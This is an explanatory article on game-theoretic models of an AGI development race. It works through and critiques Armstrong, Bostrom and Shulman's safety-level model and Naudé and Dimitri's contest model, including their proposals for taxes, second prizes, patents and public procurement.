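# Naudé and Dimitri's AGI Race Model and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's "Racing to the Precipice"

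## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, 2013 to 2016

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. If several developers are trying to build it and the first to succeed gains far more than the rest, each has a reason to hurry, and may do so by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI and Society* published a version in 2016. In 2018, the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri took up the question with a different model, about which teams enter the race and how much they invest.

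The definition of AGI is not settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, describes AGI as a family of related concepts, with some definitions referring to economically valuable tasks and others to whole professions. The choice of definition matters little for a model of a race, where the important factor is how much more the first developer gets than the second.

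The usual explanation for why that gap might be so large is that AI could speed up AI research. An AI that is good at designing AI could help to build a better successor, which could build a better one again, and a lead of a few months might then grow into one that nobody can close. This is called an intelligence explosion, and some writers conclude that the first state or company to reach it could take over the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also discuss reasons for doubt: new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, rivals may find countermeasures, and spies may steal the advantage before it matters much. But they point out that the mere possibility of dominance could set off a race, since developers only have to believe in the prize.

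A race model is a mathematical game in which several developers compete to build a technology first. Economists have used such models to study patents for decades, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces today's AI race models to work that began in 1979. Researchers usually solve such a game by finding its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. All the teams in a race might prefer that everyone be more careful, even though no team gains by being more careful alone.

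### The set-up

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because no other team gets to turn on an AI.

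Armstrong and colleagues scale the payoffs so that a team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins so long as the AI is safe, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack, who built on the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), note that at e = 0.4 another team's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. The 2013 report leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, which would require an e above 1.

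When the remaining number, µ, is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 0.1, skill hardly separates the teams, and a small cut in precautions can lift the weakest above the strongest. If µ is 10, two teams are on average more than three points apart, and the weaker one usually could not catch up even by dropping every precaution.

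*Superintelligence 28*, a March 2015 post for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, explains why a team might choose an s above 0. If precautions had only drawbacks, nobody would take any, even without rivals, but a winner whose AI causes a disaster gains nothing. In the model, each team weighs how much a higher s slows it down against the greater chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins, which is equal to s.

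The teams' choices depend on what they know about capability. Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three cases: teams that know nobody's capability, including their own; teams that know only their own; and teams that know everyone's. They defend the first case, in which teams don't know even their own capability, as a fair description of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what money and people they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there.

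### Three equilibria

The first case is no information. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n, and one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The cut changes the result only if the team's best rival was ahead by less than ε, and with capabilities spread evenly over a range of length µ, the chance of that is ε/µ, however many teams there are.
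- Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es to the team. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/µ.
- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives **s = µ/(en)**. If µ is larger than en, the loss outweighs the gain even at complete safety, and every team stays at s = 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. In practice, teams could reach this equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others.

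With public information the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its capability lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore unattractive when s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which means s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest such level, **s = Δ/e**, capped at 1. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the runner-up could then win only by giving up all precautions, which would make disaster certain. The average lead between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1), so for µ below e the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). For µ above e, the formula gains a term for races in which the lead is big enough for complete safety,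 and the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

With private information, teams know more than in one of these cases and less than in the other, but the risk does not always fall in between. A team that knows it is strong expects to win anyway, so cutting safety mostly endangers a prize it would have won. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose, so it has little to lose by cutting safety to improve its chances. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses **s = c/(en − e + 1)**, again capped at 1, and the strongest team wins. With k = en − e + 1, the risk is 1 − µn/((n + 1)k) when µ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when it is above.

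In the simplest example, µ = 1 and e = 1. Two ignorant teams each choose s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets s to half that capability. The stronger team's capability averages 2/3, so average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. If all capabilities are public, the average lead is 1/3 and the risk is again 2/3. With five teams, the risks in these three cases are 4/5, 5/6 and 5/6, respectively. The table gives these and other cases, calculated from the formulas above.

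| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

The zeros deserve limited weight because they depend on the assumption that a team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a fixed disadvantage in the race, which no developer of a real AI can count on. The comparisons between rows and columns are more useful than the individual values.

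### What raises and lowers the risk

A higher µ, which means that skill matters more, lowers the risk in all three cases because a team gains less by skimping on precautions. Near µ = 0, where skill barely matters, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology. Their one suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks adds little speed.

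Lower enmity reduces the risk, as one would expect. With two teams and µ = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67% to 42% with public information, and from 50% to zero when the teams have no information. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman see more room for action on enmity, through building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Teams on better terms might also agree to leave the equilibrium and all be more careful at once, which matters most when µ is low.

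"Racing to the Precipice" calls its finding about information surprising. Ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public information. Every ignorant team chooses a safety level of µ/(en). With private information, even the strongest possible team, at c = µ, chooses µ/(en − e + 1), which is never higher than µ/(en), and weaker teams choose less. With public information, the leader's safety averages at most µ/(e(n + 1)), which is also lower than µ/(en). A leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut safety, and among several teams there is usually one close behind.

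Whether more information increases the danger depends on e and µ. At e = 1, public information is at least as dangerous as private information, and more dangerous once µ exceeds 1. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, private information is more dangerous, with two teams facing a risk of 56%, compared with 42% under public information. As skill gains more weight, public information becomes more dangerous again. With private information, a bad outcome requires a weak winner, and the winner is weak only if all the teams are, so for large µ the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, a bad outcome requires only that the second-placed team be close behind the winner, so the risk shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ.

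The practical implications of this finding are also less clear than they seem. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might share more about their capabilities when skill and enmity are both low, and otherwise keep that knowledge secret, but they add that secrecy can hinder the trust that lowers enmity. *AI race*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, adds that the finding itself might encourage a culture of secrecy among rival teams if it became widely known. The finding is also specific to this game. In later work, as *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes, knowledge of a rival's capability can either raise or lower the risk.

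The last factor is the number of teams. More teams generally mean more danger, and with no information or public information this holds until the risk reaches zero. With private information, however, adding teams can reduce the risk. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and about 0.5% with five. Only teams with low capability take risks here, and five teams are much less likely to all be weak than two are. With public information, the same increase in teams raises the risk from 8.1% to 18.7%.

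The exception is narrow. At e = 0.5, the risk curves for two and five teams cross at µ ≈ 3.8, where the risk has already fallen to about 5%. In high-risk races, extra teams increase the risk whatever the teams know. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge, and think that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

### What the model leaves out

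In *Superintelligence 28*, part of the early LessWrong discussion of the model, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted a basic assumption of the model, that safety and capability trade off in the way the race dynamic requires. Developers may care about safety for its own sake, customers may reward careful firms, and an AI that has to work closely with people over long periods may need to be safe to be useful. In those cases, precautions do not lower a team's score and might even raise it. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and saw its main value in testing assumptions and prompting richer models.

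A commenter in the same thread replied that this hardly matters in practice, because cases where incentives already favour safety need no help, and people who want to change policy should look at cases where incentives work against it. That seems a fair answer about where to put effort, but it doesn't justify the model's numerical results. How closely real AI development resembles c − s is an empirical question, and the model assumes the answer. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the journal version, added a condition to the abstract, saying that the results point to ways of making AI development safer "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

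The model leaves out several features of a more realistic race. Teams cannot invest in capability, which is assigned by chance, so they can go faster only by being less careful. A real company can also raise money, hire people and buy computers. The number of teams, n, is fixed from the start, so no team can stay out because its odds are poor or give up when it finds itself far behind. The advice about mergers is also less reliable than it sounds, because a merged team draws its capability from the same range as any other team and gains nothing from pooling its people.

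The model also does not represent change over time. Each team chooses its safety level, s, once, and the race ends when the scores are determined. Teams cannot earn money from half-finished systems or become more careful after a near miss. Leaving out the response to near misses could matter a good deal, since a developer who came to believe that its next system might cause a catastrophe would have a strong reason to change s.

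Finally, the model has no government. Armstrong and colleagues address their advice to somebody who can redirect research, build trust and bring teams together, but the game has no such player, and it includes no taxes, subsidies, regulations or public contracts. Naudé and Dimitri then asked how a government could change who races and how hard.

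## Naudé and Dimitri's contest model, 2018 to 2020

Wim Naudé, of Maastricht University, and Nicola Dimitri, of the University of Siena, considered what the earlier model meant for government policy. If fewer teams make a disaster less likely, someone has to reduce their number. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), they wrote that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had left open "precisely how government can steer the number of competing teams". Naudé and Dimitri also asked how policy could make capability matter more, and whether a government should tax AI or nationalise it.

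The IZA Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn released the paper for discussion in August 2018. The journal version, *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020), appeared in the same journal as the earlier model, online in 2019 and in print in June 2020. Both versions contain the same model and propositions.

### How the contest works

In an all-pay contest, every entrant pays for its effort, whether it wins or loses. A losing election candidate doesn't get the advertising money back, and a laboratory that comes second in research has still paid its staff. Naudé and Dimitri use a version based on the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 work, in which spending more only improves a team's chances. In some other versions, the biggest spender is certain to win.

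They begin with two teams. The team that builds a dominant AGI gets a prize worth 1, and a team that fails gets 0. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, the team's chance of winning is given by the contest function:

**p = a·x / (b + x + y)**

- The number a, between 0 and 1, is the highest chance the team could reach with its technology and knowledge, however much it spent.
- The number b, which is zero or more, is the difficulty of the research for that team. If b = 1 and there is no rival, investing 1 gets the team half of a, and investing 4 gets it four-fifths of a. If b were zero, a team without a rival would get all of a for the smallest investment.
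- The rival's investment y has the same effect as extra difficulty.

The two teams' chances usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that nobody builds AGI.

The prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs k (c in the paper), so a team's expected profit is p − kx. At k = 0.1, ten units of investment cost as much as AGI is worth to the winner.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team maximises its chance of winning rather than this profit, on the condition that it does not expect to lose money. More investment always raises p, so a team keeps investing until its expected profit falls to zero, which happens when a·x/(b + x + y) = kx. Dividing by x and rearranging gives x + y = a/k − b.

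The right-hand side is the team's competition coefficient, **r = a/k − b** (ρ in the paper). It is the total investment by both teams at which this team just breaks even. A team's best response is therefore to invest r − y, which brings the total to r. If the rival invests r or more, the team stays out, because even its first unit would lose money.

### Why only one team enters

Suppose k = 0.1 and b = 1 for both teams, and a is 0.5 for team 1 and 0.4 for team 2. Then r is 4 for team 1 and 3 for team 2. Team 2 starts alone and invests 3. Team 1 then invests 1, which brings the total to 4. Team 2 is now losing money and cuts back to 2, so team 1 goes up to 2. Team 2 cuts back to 1, and team 1 goes up to 3. After one more round, team 2 has left and team 1 is investing 4.

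This is the only Nash equilibrium. If both teams invested, the total would have to equal both 4 and 3. Team 1 wins with probability 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.40, and its costs are also 0.40, so its expected profit is zero. The probability that nobody builds AGI is 0.60.

In the general version, Proposition 1, the team with the higher r invests r and the other invests nothing. If neither r is above zero, neither team invests. If the two values of r are equal, the teams can divide a total investment of r between them in any proportion, including one team investing all of it. Naudé and Dimitri extend this to any number of teams. Those that tie for the highest r share the investment, and the rest invest nothing.

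It is odd to call this a race, because rivals never make any team spend more in this equilibrium. Team 1 would invest 4 even if team 2 did not exist, since it is always willing to spend until it breaks even. In the tied case, total investment is r however many teams share it. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the whole problem is pressure from rivals.

### Teams that want profit

Naudé and Dimitri then assume that the stronger team, team 1, maximises its expected profit instead. It stops investing once the next unit would cost more than it adds to the expected prize, so its best response to y becomes √((a/k)(b + y)) − (b + y). With no rival, team 1 would invest √5 − 1, or about 1.24, instead of 4.

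That leaves room for team 2, which is still maximising its chance of winning and will enter whenever team 1 invests less than 3. In equilibrium, team 1 invests 0.8 and team 2 invests 2.2. Their chances of winning are 0.10 and 0.22, so the weaker team is now more than twice as likely to build AGI. Under Proposition 2, team 2 enters if its r is above what team 1 would invest alone. In the example, any team with an a above about 0.22 would enter, which is less than half of team 1's 0.5.

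The paper does not solve the case in which both teams maximise profit, the usual assumption about firms. Applying the profit-maximising response to both teams gives investments of about 1.21 and 0.76, so both enter. If only team 2 maximises profit, team 1 still invests 4 and team 2 still stays out.

| Team 1 maximises | Team 2 maximises | Team 1 invests | Team 2 invests | Team 1 wins | Team 2 wins | Nobody wins |
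|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | Either | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Profit | Chance of winning | 0.8 | 2.2 | 10% | 22% | 68% |
| Profit | Profit | 1.21 | 0.76 | 20.3% | 10.3% | 69.4% |

The prize is winner-takes-all in every row. Team 2 stays out in the first row because team 1 is willing to spend its entire expected prize on winning. Naudé and Dimitri's abstract attributes the result to a winner-takes-all race in which players have to invest, which is too general because the result also depends on the assumption about goals.

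Under both goals, a team enters if its rivals' total investment is below its own r, because its first unit of investment is then worthwhile. If the strongest team wants to win at any affordable cost, it raises the total to its own r, which is higher than any other team's. If it wants profit, it stops earlier. Six identical profit-maximising teams, each with a = 0.5, would all enter and invest about 0.56 each.

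The outcome also depends on the model's assumption that teams choose their investments simultaneously. If a profit-maximising team 1 could commit first, it would invest 3, just enough to keep team 2 out, and expect a profit of 0.075 instead of the 0.02 in the second row of the table. A large early investment that rivals can see, such as a data centre, might have this effect. So there can be just one entrant when teams maximise profit, but for a different reason from the one in Proposition 1.

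The paper is inconsistent about which goal brings in more teams. Just before presenting the model, Naudé and Dimitri write that more teams will compete if the strongest firm maximises its chance of success instead of its profit. Their Proposition 2 gives the opposite result, and they correctly explain that a profit-maximising leader invests less, so a weaker team is not discouraged.

It is hard to say which goal is more realistic. Naudé and Dimitri mention both money and an almost religious belief in technology as reasons to race. A founder with that belief might well spend everything investors will provide, but companies that sell shares to the public have to promise a profit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes developers with mixed motives. A leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale included both a path to a valuation above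 $2 trillion and a warning that the company's technology could pose existential risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", a consideration that neither goal in the model includes.

### Will there never be many teams?

Naudé and Dimitri conclude from Proposition 1 that the number of teams competing for AGI is unlikely ever to be very large, given how hard AGI is to achieve. In the 2018 version, they call this "a positive conclusion", since more teams would make AI harder to control. The journal version omits that phrase but keeps the conclusion.

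As evidence, they cite figures showing that three firms, Amazon, IBM and Google, dominated American patent applications in fields such as machine learning. They acknowledge that the figures leave out Chinese firms such as Tencent and Alibaba, and estimate that at most about half a dozen teams in the world could seriously compete.

The model predicts only one entrant unless teams tie exactly, so the 2018 count of half a dozen was evidence against it, though Naudé and Dimitri present this small number as support. If six teams had coefficients of 4.00, 3.99, 3.98 and so on, the first would invest 4 and the other five nothing. Under Proposition 1, all six would enter only if they had the same r, and no ordinary process would keep the technology, difficulty and costs of six organisations in such exact balance.

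It also does not follow from Proposition 1 that few teams will compete because AGI is difficult. Making AGI harder for everyone by the same amount lowers every r equally, and the strongest team is still the only one to enter until its own r reaches zero. In the example, raising b from 1 to 4.5 cuts team 1's investment from 4 to 0.5 and leaves the number of entrants at one. If teams maximise profit, greater difficulty does reduce the number of entrants. At b = 3.5, team 1 invests about 0.68 and team 2, whose r is now 0.5, drops out. Naudé and Dimitri's argument would have worked better with profit maximisation, which they did not use for their main result.

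By late 2026 there were more than half a dozen serious developers, though counts differ. According to Basu, six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, agreeing to police themselves on safety. Five of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop leading models, and the sixth, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades leading companies on their safety practices, covers those five developers and four others, China's Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai and France's Mistral. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of industry data, refers to six leading AI firms in China. Together with the five American developers and Mistral, that makes about a dozen.

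Rendall and colleagues cite a much looser count, a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes would not have met Naudé and Dimitri's standard of being able to compete seriously. Yet they were funded, whereas in the model a team with no realistic prospect of breaking even invests nothing.

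Patents turned out to be a poor guide to the field. Of the three firms that led the 2018 patent figures, only Google signed the accord or is among the nine companies in the index. Alibaba, which those figures left out, is one of the nine.

If "never very large" means fewer than twenty or so, the forecast has held up reasonably well, but this is little evidence for the model. About a dozen organisations are investing heavily, and they are not level with one another. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best model on its cyber-capability index among those whose weights anyone can download, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Under Proposition 1, a team that is clearly behind and has costs no lower than the leader's should not invest at all.

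One possible explanation is that the leaders are holding back for profit, as in Proposition 2. Trailing developers may also earn enough from weaker models to justify the effort, as in the case of a second prize. Or the teams may disagree about who is ahead. Suppose each team expects to be the only entrant, and team 2 believes its a is 0.6 when it is really 0.4. Team 1 invests 4 and team 2 invests 5. Each then has a 20% chance of winning, and both lose money on average. The contest model rules out such disagreement by assuming that every team knows all the coefficients.

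### The two models compared

Naudé and Dimitri present their work as building on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but the two games have little in common apart from the prize.

| | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Naudé and Dimitri |
|---|---|---|
| What a team chooses | Safety level | Investment |
| Number of teams | Fixed in advance | Follows from the teams' choices |
| Differences between teams | Skill, drawn at random | Highest chance a, difficulty b and unit cost k |
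| Goal | Best expected outcome, with disasters and rivals' successes included | Highest chance of winning without an expected loss |
| A rival's success | Costs the team e, its enmity | Worth 0, the same as nobody succeeding |
| Information about capabilities | Three cases, from none to full | Full |
| Does somebody build AGI? | Always | Not necessarily |
| Risk of disaster | 1 minus the winner's safety level | Not in the model |

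Some of the contest model's additions are useful. Teams can stay out of the race, they can spend money to go faster, and they can all fail. Because success is uncertain, the chance of AGI can fall as the number of teams rises. In the example, a single team that wants to win has a 40% chance of building AGI, while two profit-maximising teams have about 31% between them. Someone worried about AGI arriving at all would therefore prefer the case with two teams, unlike someone worried about the number of competitors.

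The contest model handles information less well than "Racing to the Precipice" does. Naudé and Dimitri say that r summarises, among other things, the openness of information and the size of the winner's advantage. The advantage can enter through k, since doubling the prize halves the relative cost of each unit, but no term in a/k − b represents openness. The earlier paper's finding that ignorance is safest therefore has no counterpart in the contest model. The model also omits enmity. A losing team does not care whether its rival succeeded or nobody did, so building trust between teams would change nothing.

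Capability also means something different in the contest model. Naudé and Dimitri summarise the earlier result about µ, the weight of skill, as showing that more capable teams take fewer risks. That is true of an individual team that knows only its own skill. With public information, however, raising every team's skill by the same amount would leave the winner's lead, and so the risk, unchanged. Nobody can cut corners in the contest model, so it cannot be used to answer their question of how policy could raise the importance of capability.

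The biggest gap in the model is its treatment of safety. A team gets the full prize for building AGI whether or not it is safe, and no choice the team makes affects the danger. Naudé and Dimitri therefore have to assume that fewer teams means less danger, an assumption they take from "Racing to the Precipice". They quote that paper's remark that too many teams might cause a race to the bottom, but leave out the exception for private information that immediately follows. The omission matters little in practice because the exception is so narrow.

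Combining the two models creates a more serious problem. If only one team enters, as in Proposition 1, that team would have no rival in the earlier game. It would therefore choose complete safety, and a government would have no danger to reduce. Naudé and Dimitri say only that control may be less difficult than people assume.

Adding safety precautions to the contest can leave only the careless team in the race. Suppose precautions raise a team's unit cost, and only team 1 takes them. In the example, team 1's r falls to 3 when its unit cost reaches 0.125, which is 25% above the original. If precautions raise the cost further, team 2 has the higher coefficient, and team 1 has to drop some of its precautions or leave the race. If it leaves, team 2 invests 3 and builds AGI with a probability of 0.30. Rendall and colleagues also worry that real developers willing to abandon safety may build AGI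 first.

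## What Naudé and Dimitri proposed that governments do

Naudé and Dimitri considered what a government could do if it expected the winning AGI to be unfriendly, perhaps because the winner had skimped on safety. They thought a ban on AGI research was infeasible and instead proposed a second prize, public procurement, a tax on unfriendly AGI and changes to patent law. Only the second prize and the tax appear in their equations.

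### A second prize for lesser systems

A second prize is a reward for an advanced AI that falls short of the dominant AGI. Suppose it is worth a fraction α of the main prize, and d is the highest chance a team could have of winning only this prize. The second prize then raises a team's expected reward by as much as increasing its a to a + αd would. By Corollary 2 of the paper, Proposition 1 still holds with this higher value, so only the team with the highest r enters.

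In the running example, team 1's a is 0.5. If α is 0.2 and d is 0.5, a + αd is 0.6 and r rises from 4 to 5. Team 1 therefore invests 5 instead of 4, and its chance of building AGI rises from 0.40 to about 0.42. The team also has a 0.42 chance of building only the lesser system.

A prize for stopping short of AGI makes AGI slightly more likely, because the same spending counts towards both. Naudé and Dimitri recognise this in *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, a short article for general readers, where they write that the prize would "make public control even more urgent". Yet in their paper they recommend the prize as a form of public control. They hope that teams will use the extra money to build a better and friendlier AGI, but in the model investment only raises the chance of success. Such a prize would make more sense if work on lesser systems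 drew people and computers away from AGI, which the model does not allow.

Naudé and Dimitri also contradict themselves on how a second prize affects the number of teams. They say in one place that it may reduce the number that can afford to take part, and in another that it will bring in more competitors. Corollary 2 supports neither claim. With the same d, team 2's r rises from 3 to 4, which is still below team 1's 5. The prize changes the number of entrants only if nobody would otherwise have raced. At b = 5.5, for instance, team 1's r is −0.5 without the prize and 0.5 with it, so the prize starts a race.

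If the leader maximises profit, however, a second prize attracts weaker teams. It lowers the minimum a that a rival needs to enter against team 1 from about 0.22 to about 0.14.

### A tax on unfriendly AGI

The tax would fall on the team that builds the dominant AGI. The government would give the AGI a friendliness score f, from 0 (least desirable) to 1 (most desirable), and set the tax rate at t = 1 − f. A team would keep a share f of the prize, so its competition coefficient would become fa/k − b.

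If every team faces a 50% tax, team 1's investment falls from 4 to 1.5 and its chance of success falls from 0.40 to 0.30. With an 80% tax, it stops investing. Naudé and Dimitri point out that a tax is mathematically a negative second prize, which makes it odd to recommend both. In the example, a 20% tax cancels the second prize of 0.2, and team 1 invests 4 again.

The best argument for the tax, which Naudé and Dimitri do not work out, is that it can change which team races, because the rate depends on friendliness. Suppose team 1's AGI would score 0.4 for friendliness and team 2's would score 0.8. The tax lowers team 1's r to 1 and team 2's only to 2.2, so team 2, which is technically weaker but safer, becomes the only entrant. It builds AGI with a probability of about 0.28. If the friendliness score f is the probability that an AGI is safe, the chance of an unsafe AGI falls from 0.24 to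 about 0.06.

The tax also makes it easier for a careful team to stay in the race. Without it, team 2 overtakes team 1 once precautions raise team 1's unit cost above 0.125. With the tax, if the precautions earn team 1 a score of 0.8 while team 2 scores 0.4, team 1's unit cost can rise to 0.25 before team 2 overtakes it.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the tax's effect depends on what the teams know about capabilities. One example has five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and f equal to the safety level s. If the teams have no information, the tax raises their safety level from 0.2 to 0.4, and the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. With public information, the risk stays at 83%, because the runner-up gets nothing by losing and will cut safety to win even a heavily taxed prize. A flat tax would have no effect in either case.

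The tax also has practical problems. Teams decide how much to invest long before there is an AGI to score, so they have to predict f. Random errors in the score would matter little in the model, because only the expected score counts. But a team that learned to raise its score without making its AGI safer would still get a lower tax rate.

Collecting the tax is even harder. The rate is highest for the most dangerous AGI, and after a disaster there may be no government left to collect it. Even without a disaster, a company that controlled a dominant AGI might be able to refuse to pay.

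Countries may also compete to offer lower taxes. Naudé and Dimitri discuss tax havens and loopholes and call for global coordination, but they think the need is "perhaps not acute" because only a handful of countries do most advanced AI research. In their own model, however, one untaxed competitor is enough to cause a problem. If team 2 works in a country without the tax, team 2 wins the race whenever team 1's tax rate is above 20%.

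### Patents on what an AGI invents

An AGI could make inventions, and if its owner could patent them all, the first developer would have an even larger advantage. Naudé and Dimitri therefore suggest changing patent law and the legal status of such inventions. They expect patent protection to increase the number of competing teams, but leave modelling this effect to future research.

Their existing model can partly test this. If patents double the value of the prize, team 1's r rises to 9 and team 2's to 7. Still only one team enters, but it invests more than twice as much. As with the second prize, more teams enter only if the leader invests less to increase its profit. Weaker patents would work much like a flat tax, reducing investment in both friendly and unfriendly AGI.

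The table compares these policies, assuming that each team maximises its chance of winning.

| Policy | Team 1's r | Team 2's r | Who enters | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | Team 1 | 40% |
| Second prize of 0.2 | 5 | 4 | Team 1 | 42% |
| 50% tax on both teams | 1.5 | 1 | Team 1 | 30% |
| 80% tax on both teams | 0 | −0.2 | Nobody | 0% |
| Tax of 1 − f, with scores of 0.4 and 0.8 | 1 | 2.2 | Team 2 | 28% |
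| 50% tax on team 1 only | 1.5 | 3 | Team 2 | 30% |
| Patents that double the prize | 9 | 7 | Team 1 | 45% |

### Public procurement

In public procurement of innovation, a government pays to have a new product developed on terms it sets. Naudé and Dimitri present this as the practical way to offer a second prize, but they expect it to do much more.

First, the government could require limits on an AGI's design. Drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, Naudé and Dimitri suggest building in ethical values, giving the AGI no goals of its own, or developing it in a virtual world without direct contact with the real one. Chalmers doubted that such confinement could be guaranteed. The government could also buy complementary technologies, such as those that link human and artificial intelligence.

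Second, procurement could coordinate developers who would otherwise compete. One successful effort to build a friendly AGI could benefit every country, so Naudé and Dimitri want a coalition of governments, such as the European Union, to lead it. They acknowledge that this amounts to nationalising AGI. They prefer to combine such a coalition with a high tax on unfriendly AGI.

The equations contain no buyer, contract or design requirement, so none of this follows from the model. Proposition 1 does offer a different argument for procurement. If team 2 is the more careful team and the government pays a quarter of its costs, team 2's unit cost falls to 0.075 and its r rises to about 4.3, so it enters and team 1 stays out. The subsidy costs the government about 11% of what AGI is worth to the winner. Like the tax, the subsidy works only if the government can tell which team is safer.

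Procurement might also make a race more dangerous. In their general article, Naudé and Dimitri list transparency and wider public knowledge of AI among the benefits of procurement. But in the earlier model, public information about capabilities is never safer than ignorance. The paper cites that finding in support of a coalition. A coalition would help if it included every serious developer, but if some stayed outside, openness could intensify the race.

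Naudé and Dimitri later modelled procurement mathematically in *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but only for narrow AI, which does specific tasks. They say there that the 2020 paper had modelled procurement, which overstates what that paper did. In the book chapter *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion* (2024), Naudé, Gries and Dimitri again use a simple model to argue that procurement can reward ethical AI.

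In the 2021 model, a company with expected sales R decides whether to develop an AI system. Spending more raises its chance of success, but by less and less. It does not invest if R is too small. The government then offers a contract that pays more for success than for failure, and the company's chance of getting the contract rises with the system's ethical level. A big enough gap between the two payments makes investment worthwhile.

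This fills one gap in the 2020 paper, since a company that ignores ethics gets no contract. But the model assumes that money spent on ethics improves the chance of technical success as much as ordinary research does. Taken literally, this means the company should spend its whole budget on ethics, because that raises its chance of a contract without reducing its chance of technical success. The model therefore has no conflict between speed and safety. It also no longer describes a race, because rivals affect a company only through its chance of winning the contract.

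The existing procedure that Naudé and Dimitri recommend also suits AGI poorly. In the European Union's pre-commercial procurement, companies first submit designs, some then build prototypes, and a smaller group produces a few units for testing. The European Commission recommends keeping at least two companies until the end, so that no single supplier dominates. This may suit the scheme's hospital projects, which included a telemedicine system for intensive care, but it preserves the competition that the AGI proposal was meant to reduce. If companies will not cooperate under this procedure, Naudé and Dimitri suggest the EU's innovation partnership, which combines development and purchase in one contract.

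### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added one to the 2016 model. They write that Naudé and Dimitri "do not discuss safety", which is a fair description of Naudé and Dimitri's basic contest but not of their policy discussion.

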